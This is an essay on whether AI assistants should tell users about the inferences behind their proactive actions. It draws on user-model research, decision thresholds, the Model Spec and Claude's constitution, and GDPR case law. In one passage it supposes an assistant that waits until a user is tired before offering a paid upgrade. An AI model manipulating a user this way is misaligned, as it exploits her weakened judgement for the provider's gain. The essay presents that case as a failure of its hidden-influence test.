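# Should AI assistants disclose the inferences about users that drive their actions?

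## What assistants infer about users and what disclosure could include

An AI assistant is a program, now usually run on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person, such as drafting messages, managing a calendar or searching files. Most assistants wait for an instruction, but a growing number also act proactively, which means they do, offer or deliberately withhold something without being asked. Since the user has not said what she wants, the assistant has to rely on an inference, a conclusion about her that she never stated. Inference disclosure means telling her which inference led to an action, with or without the evidence for it and the system's confidence in it.

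*Proactive Computing* (Lee, 2026) describes the wider trend as a move from tools that respond to systems that infer a person's context, anticipate needs and start acting at a suitable time. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity more narrowly. An action is proactive when the system chooses the occasion or the aim, could have stayed silent, and bases its choice on beliefs about the user and what would benefit her. A reminder that goes off at an hour the user chose doesn't count, because the user set the trigger.

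Suppose a project manager named Ruth lets an assistant read her calendar and documents. Over two weeks, it logs a run of late-night edits to a report and several cancelled lunches. It infers, with a confidence of 0.78, that Ruth is overloaded, and drafts an email asking her client to move Friday's deadline. Ruth never told the assistant she had too much to do or asked it for an email. The draft appears on her screen with no explanation of why the assistant wrote it.

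### From observation to action

Several steps lie between the log and the draft. An observation is the raw record, such as an edit at 00:40 or a lunch deleted from the calendar. A memory is a fact the system takes from what Ruth said or did and keeps for later, such as "the report is due on Friday". "Ruth is overloaded" is an inference. Drafting the email is a decision, because the assistant could have kept quiet or asked her first.

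*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps, from messages to memories and from memories to inferences. In its example, a woman asks a chatbot to polish a sick-leave note and adds that she can still send a client handoff that night. The first step extracts the facts that she has a fever and will send the handoff. The second infers, with 78% confidence, that she "may feel work pressure while sick", which depends on general knowledge about workplaces. She can check a memory against what she typed, but the inference may be something she has never thought about. Commercial chatbots already let users read and delete stored memories, but a complete list of a user's memories could still omit the inference that led the chatbot to write a particular draft.

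Some systems write each step down. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presents Coco, a desktop assistant with one component that watches the screen and another that prepares help. For each short window of activity, the watching component outputs an observation, a guess at the user's immediate goal, a brief rationale, and a yes or no on offering help. When the researchers cut this output down to the yes or no, performance fell in five of six comparisons. A system like this already generates most of the text a disclosure would need, although the written rationale may not be what drove the decision.

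Inferences also differ in what they are about. "Ruth is overloaded" is a mental-state inference, about what she feels, believes, knows or intends at the moment. "A later deadline would help her" is a need inference. "Ruth habitually takes on too much" ascribes a lasting trait. Any of these can be wrong while the others are right. For example, Ruth may be overloaded and still want to keep the deadline because her holiday starts on Saturday. Tang and colleagues model a user's needs, workload and goals as separate hidden quantities that the system has to estimate. They do not include permission among these quantities. Ruth's usual acceptance of drafts is evidence of what she would agree to, but the assistant may send email in her name only if she has verifiably authorized it.

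### How a general user model works

A user model is a system's set of inferences about one person. Older user models covered a single application, such as a music service's estimate of a listener's taste. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a user model that accepts any record of activity and stores its conclusions, called propositions, as plain sentences.

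Their software takes screenshots as the person types and clicks, and a vision-language model turns these into a written account of what happened. A privacy filter discards material that the person would probably not expect the system to keep. A language model then writes a rationale connecting the account to the user, a proposition that follows from it, and a confidence score from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to a maximum of 1. A wedding invitation on the screen supports "is invited to a friend's wedding" at 1.0, while "needs to buy or rent a suit" gets 0.4 because it isn't explicitly stated. The software also links each proposition to its supporting observations and estimates how soon it will be out of date. For example, "is a PhD student" lasts for years, but "is debugging a memory leak" lasts perhaps for an afternoon.

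For each new proposition, the system searches for older ones on the same subject, and the language model rewrites them in light of the new evidence. In one example, it combined "periodically views ice cream recipes while writing" and "messaged ice cream recipes to colleague during a meeting", both with a confidence of 6, into "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. Contradictory evidence can lower a proposition's score, even to zero, at which point the system keeps the proposition but leaves it out of ordinary searches.

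Shaikh and colleagues tested the accuracy of these sentences with models built from the last 200 emails of each of 18 people. Participants judged 76% of the sentences correct, including every one with the top confidence score. Overall, the confidence scores had a Brier score (the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, where lower is better) of 0.17, only slightly better than the 0.18 or so that a system would get by attaching 0.76 to every sentence. In a second test, with screenshots from five people, accuracy was 79% and the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 a system would get by always answering 0.5. The errors came mostly from underconfidence, meaning that sentences were true more often than their scores implied. Newer models may do better, but a user who reads "0.78" will take it as a probability, and on these results it is closer to a rough ranking.

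The evidence itself can also mislead. One participant's model picked up a false interest from a phishing email and gave it fairly high confidence.

### When to act on an uncertain guess

An assistant with a confidence of 0.78 still needs a rule for deciding whether to draft the email. The standard rule comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). Its test case was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook that read each message the user opened, estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something, and could open her calendar with the details filled in. The user either has the goal or does not, and the system either acts or does not, which makes four outcomes. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. Given the probability that the user has the goal, the system should act when acting has a higher expected utility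 than doing nothing.

Suppose that the draft is worth 10 to Ruth if she needs more time, that it costs her 15 if she does not, and that silence counts as 0 either way. Write *p* for the probability that the need is real. Then:

- expected utility of drafting = 10*p* − 15(1 − *p*) = 25*p* − 15
- expected utility of silence = 0

Drafting and staying silent have equal expected value when 25*p* = 15, or *p* = 0.6. If the probability of the need is the assistant's 0.78, drafting has an expected value of 4.5 and is the better choice. At 0.5, its expected value would be −2.5. In general, acting is better than silence when the probability is above *C* / (*C* + *B*), where *B* is what acting gains over silence if the need is real and *C* is what it loses if the need is not.

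The threshold changes with the stakes, even if the inference stays the same. If the assistant sent the email instead of drafting it, the harm from a mistake might be 40, and the threshold would rise to 0.8, just above the assistant's estimated probability. Horvitz notes that a user's deep concentration on another task raises the threshold because it makes an unwanted interruption worse, while being rushed lowers it because it makes missed help worse.

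He also adds the option of asking. A question is less useful than a good draft but less annoying than a bad one. Suppose it is worth 6 if Ruth needs more time and −4 if she does not. Asking is then better than silence when the probability that she needs more time is above 0.4, and drafting is better than asking only when it is above about 0.73. Between those two values, it is best to ask Ruth whether she has too much on, which already discloses the inference.

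Recent systems still use Horvitz's comparison but get the numbers differently. In Gumbo, the assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built on their user model, a language model estimates the benefits and drawbacks as well as the probability. So many suggestions passed the test that the researchers capped them at one a minute. The weights such a rule gives to benefits and drawbacks are also guesses about what the user values, and she might dispute them as readily as the claim that she is overloaded.

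*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) splits the probability into the chance that the user needs help and the chance that the user will accept it. Its system offers help when the chance of acceptance exceeds a threshold, which falls as the chance of need rises. With a penalty of 15 for a false alarm, a penalty of 10 for missed help and a 78% chance that Ruth needs help, the system would require a 66% chance that she would accept it. This method depends on good estimates. In a simplified version with poorly calibrated probabilities, the moving threshold did worse than a fixed threshold of 50%.

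### Why designers want deeper inferences

An assistant that models only what Ruth is doing would offer to write the next paragraph of her unfinished report. To suggest moving the deadline, it needs some idea of why she is editing at midnight. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to explain why users do what they do. The system groups observations from one day that seem to share a motive or conflict with each other, has a language model write an "insight" about each group, and then repeats the process on the insights from several days. An agent called DAWN uses the results to decide what help to propose.

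For a user writing a project report, DAWN used an insight that she hopped between websites to manage difficult work, and proposed breaking the report into small tasks with scheduled breaks. A comparison agent that knew only the task's context proposed an outline. Twelve participants rated 140 such proposals on seven-point scales. DAWN's proposals scored higher for addressing underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84), and both agents' proposals scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. This is decent evidence that knowing a user's motives helps an assistant choose what to offer, but the group was small, its members already used language models a lot, and they mostly rated proposals rather than finished work.

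The deeper insights may be less accurate. Nine other participants rated DAWN-style insights and the propositions of a general user model on a scale from −3 to 3. The insights scored far higher for revealing something important about the person (1.17 against −0.37) and somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). The accuracy gap was not statistically significant, but nine people are too few to rule out a real one. Some mistakes were more about judgement than fact. One participant agreed with an insight that cooking with friends was in tension with his research, but rejected the suggestion that this was a problem. Another thought that several insights were true of her only during spring break, when the system had observed her.

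If an assistant told Ruth, "You edited the report at 00:40," she could easily check it and would probably not resent it. The inference "You take on too much because you dislike disappointing people" might lead to better help, but it relies on more interpretation, and Ruth herself may be unsure whether it is true.

### What a disclosure could contain

Disclosure is not a single switch. For Ruth's draft, the possible contents look like this:

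| Part | What Ruth might read |
|---|---|
| Data used | Calendar; edit history of documents |
| Inference | You are probably overloaded |
| Confidence | 0.78 |
| Evidence link | The late-night edits and cancelled lunches, each one open to inspection |
| Decision rule | Drafts a message when confidence exceeds 0.6 |
| Decision to stay silent | Held back two meeting suggestions this week for the same reason |

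An assistant could disclose the data it used without the conclusion it drew, or give the conclusion with no way to trace it. It could also soften the wording, and Shaikh and colleagues leave open whether users should get raw propositions, sanitized ones or none. *LEGOUI* (2026), a study of software that generates app screens from written prompts, recommends selective disclosure because giving every intermediate step equal prominence does little for users' judgement. It also distinguishes showing what the system inferred from showing what follows from that inference, which the study's own tool did less well. For example, Ruth might accept "overloaded" as a reason for one draft but object if she knew that the same inference would also mute her colleagues for a week.

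An assistant's decision to stay silent is the easiest to overlook, because nothing appears on the screen for the user to ask about. The assistant in *Anticipate and Learn* (2026) predicts what a user will need and prepares material while idle, then delivers it at once, queues it, or stores it without telling the user. LookOut offered a partial remedy in 1999. In manual mode, users could set it to show a red check mark on its icon whenever it would otherwise have acted, and they could hover over the icon to see a summary of the intended action.

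That summary was disclosure on request. An assistant can also disclose an inference before acting, by asking a question, or give the reason along with the action, or report it afterwards. The timing matters most when an action is hard to undo. Ruth can delete a draft after reading the reason for it, but if the assistant has already sent the email to her client, she learns the reason too late to stop it.

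Systems also differ in contestability, a user's power to dispute an inference and thereby change what the system does next. Horvitz's LookOut let users correct its guesses and set their own thresholds for when it would ask and when it would act. Gumbo has a page where users can edit, delete or add propositions, but it treats a thumbs-down on a suggestion as only one more observation for its model. Coco learns from dismissals and from moments when the user later got stuck, and Shao and colleagues urge that deployed versions let people inspect, correct or reset what the system has learned.

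*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes the firmest form of user correction. Its system, Tempo, infers people's long-term goals from their computer use. Users can rewrite, remove or merge inferred goals, or move an activity from one goal to another, and the software blocks later updates from overwriting these changes. Users cannot edit the records of clicks and keystrokes, because those describe events and make no claim about purpose. If Ruth changed "overloaded" to "working late by choice this month", a system using Tempo's approach would keep her version, however many midnight edits it later recorded.

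Fourteen people tried Tempo's editor after a week of observation. When the editor linked each goal to its evidence through layers of plain-language summaries, 93% found it transparent enough, compared with 43% when it showed the goals beside raw screenshots. The two views displayed goals from different versions of the system, so the format may not explain the whole difference. The layered view also took more effort to use, and two participants preferred the screenshots because they were simpler. Sapkota and colleagues expect that nobody will review every inference as a model of a user grows, and suggest showing the model to users only when goals conflict or the system is unsure.

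## Arguments of principle for and against disclosure

Saying that the assistant should tell Ruth it inferred she is overloaded could mean several things. A duty to volunteer the inference would require the assistant to put a note beside the draft, such as "I wrote this because you seem overloaded", whether or not she asks. A duty to answer would require it to reply truthfully if she asks why the draft appeared. A duty not to deny would only forbid it from giving a false explanation, such as "I draft this email before every deadline." It could still reply "I can't go into that", which would break the duty to answer. A duty to answer does little for Ruth when the assistant silently holds back meeting suggestions, since she has no reason to ask.

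### Authority over one's own mind

One argument for disclosure starts from the fact that the mind in question is Ruth's:

1. Ruth is usually better placed than the assistant to say how she feels and what she wants.
2. If the assistant acts on a conclusion about her feelings or wishes, she should be able to correct it.
3. She cannot correct a conclusion she does not know about.
4. So the assistant should let her know what it concluded.

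Ruth can surely report more reliably than a program that counts midnight edits whether she feels swamped. People are less reliable about their motives. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. The shoppers picked the right-hand pair almost four times as often as the left-hand one, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when asked. If the assistant concluded that Ruth takes on too much because she dislikes disappointing people, her denial would be evidence against that conclusion but wouldn't disprove it.

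Authority can also mean the right to decide. Decisions about the client and the deadline would still be Ruth's to make even if the assistant could predict them perfectly, so this version of the argument doesn't weaken as systems get better at predicting people's choices. OpenAI relies on something like this argument in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which it revised in October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may point out that Ruth could regret an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has made.

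Ruth can delete the draft, and an opponent of disclosure could say that this is all the control she needs. But a deletion doesn't show whether she dislikes the wording, wants to keep the deadline, or isn't overloaded at all. If the assistant guesses the wrong reason, "overloaded" stays in her user model, and the assistant later mutes her colleagues because of it. The argument for disclosure is therefore strongest for inferences that the assistant stores and reuses. There is little need to disclose a guess that affects one suggestion and is then discarded.

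It also supports volunteering the inference before any action that is hard to reverse. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop."

### The hidden-influence test

In 2012 the journalist Charles Duhigg reported in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* that Target, an American retailer, was using customers' purchases to estimate which of them were pregnant, so it could send them coupons for baby goods. Its staff worried that women would object if they realized this, so the company mixed in offers for unrelated things such as lawn mowers to make the selection look random. It found that women used the coupons as long as they did not suspect anything.

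Many people think there is something wrong with this even if the coupons were good value. One explanation is that if an influence would stop working once the person understood it, it works by getting around her judgement. Getting around someone's judgement is manipulative unless there is some special justification, so an influence that depends on staying hidden is suspect. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give a related account in *Online Manipulation* (2019), defining manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions.

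*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, offers Claude a heuristic for its attempts to influence people. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable sharing, or that it expects the person to be upset to discover, this is "a red flag for manipulation".

Ruth's draft probably passes the test, because she could still find the email useful if the assistant told her why it wrote it. Suppose instead that the assistant infers that she agrees to more when she is tired, and waits until half past midnight to offer her a paid upgrade. That offer fails the test, because telling her "I waited until you were tired" would ruin it. Both actions rest on much the same inference from the same midnight edits, so the test judges how an inference is used rather than the inference itself.

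The heuristic has two conditions, and one can be met without the other. Ruth might be upset to learn that software had studied two weeks of her late nights, even though the draft didn't depend on her not knowing. An assistant helping her colleagues plan her surprise party has to hide what it is doing, but she would probably thank it later. Askell and colleagues present the heuristic as a warning sign, not a definition, which leaves room for cases like the party.

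A more serious weakness is that the model applies the test to itself. A badly trained model might be "comfortable" with anything, and its guess about how Ruth would react is another inference about her. A developer could get better evidence by explaining an influence to a sample of users and measuring whether the influence still worked.

The test also supports disclosure only in part. An influence passes if it would still work once the assistant revealed it, so Ruth's draft passes even if nobody ever tells her. The test therefore implies a ban on certain actions and a strong duty not to deny an influence. It gives some support to a duty to answer questions, because outsiders cannot check whether influences pass if a provider refuses to answer any. It does not establish a general duty to volunteer the information, which would need another argument.

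### Consent and contextual integrity

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy in Context* (2010), explains why Ruth's decision to let the assistant read her calendar may not settle the matter, though a provider might say it does. For Nissenbaum, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from, not that it is secret or even that people control their data. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient can tell her doctor about a drinking problem in confidence, but passing the same fact to her employer breaks the norms of medicine.

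Applied to inferences, the argument goes like this:

1. Permission to use information covers the kinds of information and the uses that a person could reasonably expect when she gave it.
2. Ruth shared appointments so that the assistant could manage her time, and a conclusion about her mental strain is a different kind of information.
3. So her permission to read the calendar does not by itself cover the conclusion, and the provider should tell her that it draws such conclusions and let her refuse.

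One objection is that no information has moved, because the assistant already had the evidence. A colleague who noticed the cancelled lunches would not need Ruth's permission to conclude that she was busy. This objection is fair for a passing thought but weaker once the system stores the conclusion and uses it in other tasks, because there is then a new record about Ruth that she never supplied. The proposed legal "right to reasonable inferences" addresses the same gap between data and the conclusions drawn from it.

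Contextual integrity matters most when an assistant's conclusion about a user reaches somebody else. The drafted email might tell Ruth's client that Ruth is "struggling to keep up", which she would never have written herself. OpenAI's revised Model Spec now names contextual integrity as a principle, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site. In the main example, a woman has told ChatGPT in an earlier conversation that she is pregnant. She later asks for a message to her colleagues about changing restaurants, and the message must not reveal the pregnancy, according to Loupia's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026).

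That is an easy case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers nobody would dispute. The case also involves a memory, since the woman stated the fact herself. An inference could do more harm, because if the model had only inferred a pregnancy, a careless message might give her colleagues information that was false or that she did not yet have.

Contextual integrity does not always favour disclosure. A note reading "you seem overloaded" is itself a flow of information, and if it appears while Ruth is sharing her screen with the client, it breaks the norm that disclosure was meant to respect. A clear statement at setup that the assistant estimates workload and mood from calendars and edit times, with a way to turn this off, would meet most of the argument's requirements without a note for each inference.

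### Creepiness as a moral reason

People often express these worries by calling a technology creepy. In *A Theory of Creepy* (2013), the privacy lawyers Omer Tene and Jules Polonetsky argue that this reaction tends to arise when a new technology, or an unexpected use of an old one, conflicts with social norms that have not yet adapted to it. The company may have broken no law and caused no obvious harm. People know not to peer through a neighbour's open window, but there was no settled custom about what a shop may infer from a customer's purchases. Since these reactions are subjective and hard to generalize, Tene and Polonetsky doubt that businesses or lawmakers can turn them directly into rules. They recommend more transparency, access to data in a usable form, and attention to context.

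If their account is right, creepiness is a sign that a practice may have violated a norm, which is a reason to investigate. But the feeling can fade without anyone having shown that the practice is fine. Facebook users protested in 2006 when the site began to gather their friends' updates on one page, but within a few years most of them took the page for granted. They may have realized that it was harmless or just got used to it.

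Creepiness is a particularly poor guide to whether an assistant should disclose an inference. Target made its baby coupons seem less creepy by mixing in lawn mowers, which hid the inference that the customer was pregnant. If the aim were to avoid creepiness, concealment would often be the best way to achieve it. Ruth's discomfort on reading "you seem overloaded" still counts against disclosure, and researchers have measured such discomfort. But some of it may be a reasonable response to learning what the software was already doing, and the software would keep doing it if it said nothing.

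### Tact

Considerate people act on what they notice without announcing it. A colleague who sees Ruth yawning may offer to take the minutes, and would make things worse by adding "because you look exhausted". The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *Concealment and Exposure* (1998) that social life depends on leaving many things unacknowledged, even things everyone present knows, because once somebody says them aloud the others have to respond.

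One argument against a general duty to volunteer inferences is that acting on an observation without mentioning it is often kind, while announcing it often embarrasses the person or forces her to discuss something she would rather leave alone. If this silence is acceptable in a colleague, it should be acceptable in an assistant that does the same thing for the same reason.

OpenAI seems to accept much of this. Under its new Spec, as Mowshowitz paraphrases it, models should use what they know about a user, silently or naturally where possible. Anthropic leaves the matter to Claude's judgement. Askell and colleagues describe a user who says he must fix some code or his boss will fire him, and suggest Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it.

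The comparison with a colleague has limits. Ruth knows that she yawned in front of him, so she can easily guess why he offered to help, but she may not know that an assistant compares the times of her edits. Unlike the colleague, the assistant also keeps a score, 0.78, that determines which of her messages get through next week. And if she asked the colleague why he offered, he could say that she looked tired. Tact explains why he didn't bring it up, but it is little excuse for refusing to answer a sincere question.

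Human tact also allows white lies, such as "Oh, no reason." Askell and colleagues rule these out for Claude, along with technically true statements and selective emphasis that leave a false impression. This limits how far an assistant can soften a disclosure. "Would a later date help?" is tactful and honest. "I saw that you have a meeting on Friday" would be deceptive if the meeting had nothing to do with the draft and the assistant mentioned it to divert her from her late nights.

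### Preferring not to know

Ruth may not want a program's opinion of her state of mind, just as some patients don't want a prognosis from their doctors. Askell and colleagues give the similar example of a person exploring a difficult diagnosis, who may not want to hear how likely a treatment is to work. Claude may need to find out gently what the person wants to know. If Ruth doesn't want to hear an assistant's inferences about her, an assistant that insisted on sharing them all out of respect for her wishes would be acting against those wishes.

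The claim that Ruth would rather not know is also an inference. A provider that relied on it could justify hiding almost anything, and would have an interest in believing it. The provider can avoid this problem by asking her in advance, in general terms, whether she wants to hear about guesses about her mood whenever the assistant acts on them, only when she asks, or never. If she chooses "never", the assistant no longer has a duty to volunteer them. She can still change her mind and ask, and her choice does not permit the assistant to lie.

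Some guesses would hurt a user even if she had chosen to see them. "You take on too much because you dislike disappointing people" might sting if true and bother her for days if false. A guess that she is depressed, or that her marriage is in trouble, could do more damage. Careful wording helps a little. Askell and colleagues discuss someone whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done anything differently. They say Claude should not simply answer that nothing could have been done, but can point out that hindsight creates a clarity that wasn't available at the time.

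A provider can disclose a hurtful inference or hide it, but it can also decline to make the inference or to act on it. If a guess about Ruth's marriage is too intrusive to mention, it is probably too intrusive to use for arranging her evenings. The exception is when doing nothing would be dangerous. The case for acting on an undisclosed inference is about as strong as it can be when a user's messages suggest a risk of suicide, and the assistant can then offer a crisis line number without first announcing a diagnosis.

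### Who carries the burden

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, in *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), argue that making a system visible is not enough to make it accountable. They describe ten limits of transparency, including that it can burden individuals with finding and interpreting information, and that it can reveal a problem to people who have no power to change it.

Disclosure can let a provider blame users for failing to catch its mistakes. Suppose Ruth's assistant has a page listing 400 sentences about her, each with an edit button. One of them is wrong, and because of it the assistant sends her client an email that loses her the contract. The provider replies that the sentence was on the page and she could have corrected it. But if 76% of the sentences were true, the rate that Shaikh and colleagues found in their email test, she would have to find about 96 false ones, and new ones would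 keep arriving.

If people are responsible only for what they have a realistic chance to control, and a long list of inferences does not give them that chance, then disclosure should not reduce the provider's responsibility. This does not mean the provider should hide the list. Ruth is worse off if she has to find every error herself, but she is also worse off if she finds one by accident and cannot correct it. The objection is a reason to volunteer a few inferences, at the points where her answer would change what happens, rather than all of them.

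Ananny and Crawford also argue for looking across whole systems, including their people and institutions, instead of only inside the software. An auditor with access to many users' inferences could check whether the assistant labels every parent who works at night "overloaded", which Ruth cannot tell from her own page. Disclosure to auditors gives her no extra work, although widely publishing how a system makes inferences about people would make it easier to game.

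### What developers ask of their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to infer more than users say. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations the instructions do not cover. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to attend to a user's deeper goals, and even to standards the user might not mention if asked. Both companies demand less of their models on disclosure than on inference, and their disclosure norms emphasize different things.

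| Duty | Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To volunteer | A weak duty, which other considerations can outweigh | State the assumption or ask when a matter is unclear, sensitive or costly |
| To answer when asked | Claude may decline to share information about itself | Answer questions about the use of context fully and accurately |
| Not to deny | Almost never lie or actively deceive, and pursue no hidden agendas | Never claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something without knowing it |

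OpenAI's norm on answering is the stronger of the two. KIberblick reports that, under the Spec, models should also keep what a user said separate from what the model concluded, and never let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. One of the Spec's examples is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if the payee's bank details have changed. By that standard, Ruth's assistant should ask before sending her client an email. Whether it should explain an unsent draft depends on whether "overloaded" counts as sensitive, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

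According to KIberblick, OpenAI also wants users never to have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization. A model could achieve this by disclosing how it used information about them. It could also personalize so smoothly that the question never came up, but that would leave Ruth no better informed.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (Askell and colleagues) gives more room for withholding. It allows the "operator", the business that builds a product on Claude, to keep information from users for business reasons. If Ruth's employer supplied the assistant and told it not to discuss estimates of workload, Claude could decline to explain the draft, but it could not pretend there was nothing to explain. The constitution's closest example is a confidential system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. Claude may keep the contents private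 but should tell a user who asks that the prompt exists. If the same rule applied to inferences, the assistant would tell Ruth that it used an assessment it cannot share, and she could then raise the matter with her employer.

The constitution also holds Claude to a higher standard for things it does on its own judgement than for things someone told it to do, and compares this to a financial adviser who moves a client's money without being asked. The passage is about harm, but the same reasoning applies to disclosure. Ruth would know why the email existed if she had requested it, but she did not, so only the assistant can tell her the reason.

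Both companies describe how they intend their models to behave, and both acknowledge that the models sometimes behave differently. OpenAI tested its models against an earlier version of its Spec and found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures average over many kinds of rule, so a model could score well and still explain its inferences badly.

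## What the law requires to be disclosed about inferences

Under European and Californian law, Ruth could usually find out that her assistant had marked her as overloaded, but only if she asked. Neither law generally requires the assistant to tell her this when it shows her the draft, or to explain why it wrote the draft. Lawyers disagree about whether rules written mainly to control data collection also give people enough control over the conclusions that companies draw from the data.

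### Control over inputs and control over conclusions

The main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people rights against a "controller", the organization that decides why and how to use their data. If Ruth pays for the assistant herself, the controller is probably the company that runs it. If her employer supplies it, the controller is probably the employer, so she would have to send her requests there.

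The GDPR lets Ruth see the personal data a controller holds about her and have mistakes corrected. In some circumstances she can also have data deleted or object to its use. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), argue that these rights work much better for the data a system takes in than for the inferences it produces. A controller must correct a wrong entry in Ruth's calendar, but its duty to revise an inference that she is overloaded is far less clear. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because controllers can more often resist requests about them by citing their own interests, such as trade secrets.

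Their diagnosis draws on two rulings of the Court of Justice of the EU, the Union's highest court. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal memos in which officials had analysed their cases. The Court decided that the facts about the applicants in the memos were personal data but that the legal analysis was not, because an applicant could check the accuracy of a date of birth but not of a legal argument. The GDPR's predecessor entitled the applicants to a full, intelligible summary of their data, but not to the memos themselves.

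The Court interpreted personal data more broadly in *Nowak* (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked for his marked script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. However, Nowak could not use the right of correction to improve his answers after the exam. Wachter and Mittelstadt interpret the two cases to mean that anyone who disputes an assessment should rely on the rules for that kind of decision, such as an exam board's appeals procedure. Public bodies often have such rules, but in a shorter account of their argument, they point out that private companies are less likely to.

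After *Nowak*, "Ruth is overloaded" is almost certainly personal data. The reasoning behind it is less clearly so. Some assistants store a written rationale, such as "late edits and cancelled lunches suggest that she has too much to do". Like the examiner's comment, this is an assessment of one person, but like the Dutch official's analysis, it explains how someone got from facts to a conclusion. I think the examiner's comment is the closer comparison on the facts, though a controller that wanted to withhold the rationale could cite *YS*.

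### The proposed right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right that would apply to "high-risk" inferences. An inference could be high-risk if it invades a person's privacy or damages her reputation, or is likely to do so later. It could also be high-risk if it is hard to verify and someone uses it to make an important decision, such as whether to give her a loan. They consider requiring both kinds of risk, but think the right would then probably cover too few inferences. The right would apply even if a person made the final decision.

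Before using such inferences on a large scale, a controller would have to justify three things:

1. **The data.** Why is it acceptable to draw this inference from this data? Ruth's provider would have to defend using deleted lunches as evidence about her state of mind.
2. **The inference.** Why is the conclusion relevant to the purpose? An estimate of workload has an obvious connection with moving a deadline, but little with choosing which advertisements to show her.
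3. **The reliability.** Are the data and methods accurate enough? The provider would need to show how often people it labelled "overloaded" really were.

The duty to disclose would begin only with widespread use, so companies could still experiment. At a minimum, they would have to say what they were trying to infer and how much they relied on stand-ins for sensitive traits. They would also have to reveal unexpected connections, such as judging someone's creditworthiness from the way she clicks.

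A 2010 German law on credit scoring, since replaced, is a precedent. It required scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and it banned scores that relied on a person's address alone. A company that used addresses at all had to tell the people concerned.

Some assistants would struggle to meet the reliability requirement, since the confidence scores Shaikh and colleagues tested were only a rough guide to accuracy.

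The proposal would also let people challenge an inference afterwards. Ruth could tell the controller that its conclusion was wrong, or that it had used irrelevant or intrusive evidence, and supply more information. Wachter and Mittelstadt expect this to work well for verifiable claims, such as "Jessie is a homeowner", because both sides benefit from accurate records. Nobody can yet verify a prediction such as "Jade will default on a loan in the next five years". Jade could dispute it, but the controller could consider her argument and keep its opinion, since the proposal leaves companies free to make their own decisions.

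That is rather weak for an assistant. A lender has its own money at stake and some claim to form its own view of an applicant. An assistant that is supposed to work for Ruth has much less reason to insist that she is overloaded after she has denied it. Tempo already gives users more power than the proposed right would, because they can permanently overrule its inferences.

### How later rulings changed the law

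Since 2019 the Court has strengthened people's rights over conclusions about them. *OT* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian rule that heads of publicly funded bodies declare their private interests. An ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, and a declaration that named someone's partner could indirectly reveal that person's sexual orientation. The Court held that the GDPR's special protection for data about sexual orientation, health, political opinions and a few other subjects also covers data from which someone could deduce such facts. In a case about Meta the next year, it added that the protection applies regardless of whether the deduction is correct or the company set out to make it.

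If Ruth's assistant went from inferring that she was overloaded to inferring that she may be depressed, it would therefore be creating health data, even if she was well. The provider would normally need her explicit consent, and to get it would have to tell her what kind of conclusion it intended to draw. This is the strongest duty in EU law to tell users something about an assistant's inferences without being asked, although it covers the kind of inference and not each result.

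*OT* may be too broad. A lunch at a kosher restaurant or a regular gap on Friday afternoons could suggest someone's religion, so on a literal reading much of an ordinary calendar would need special protection. "Overloaded" is a borderline case because it could mean stress, which can be a medical matter, or just too many meetings.

*SCHUFA* (2023) dealt with Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A bank had refused a loan to a German applicant after getting a low score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The Court saw that this argument would leave the applicant unable to get an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have to. It ruled that producing the score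 was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that the ruling left open how much the agency had to explain.

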